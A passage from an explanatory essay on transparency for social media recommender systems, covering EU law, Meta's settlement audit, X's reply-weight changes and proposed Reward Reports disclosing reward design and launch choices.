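The EU's law provides much stronger checks than voluntary reporting, which relies on the company's honesty. Regulators can demand an explanation of how a recommender works, and approved researchers can request data. But the law does not specifically require platforms to publicly disclose the horizon of a reinforcement learning system or whether its reward includes return visits. Outsiders would need this information to judge whether the system has an incentive to change its users.

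Meta's settlement gives very few people deep access to the company's information. An independent auditor can examine raw data and internal documents to check whether Meta is keeping its promises. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data.

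Platforms have a legitimate reason to keep some details private, because spammers could exploit exact weights. A platform could give the weights to auditors and publish the rest. When X changed its weights on replies to reduce ragebait, for example, a public log could have recorded the date, the aim and the measured result. Instead, outsiders had to rely on comments by the company's former head of product.

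A Reward Report would also need to cover how the company chooses which versions to launch. Otherwise the report could accurately describe a ranker trained to predict satisfaction and still mislead readers, if the company launches only the versions that increase time in the app.
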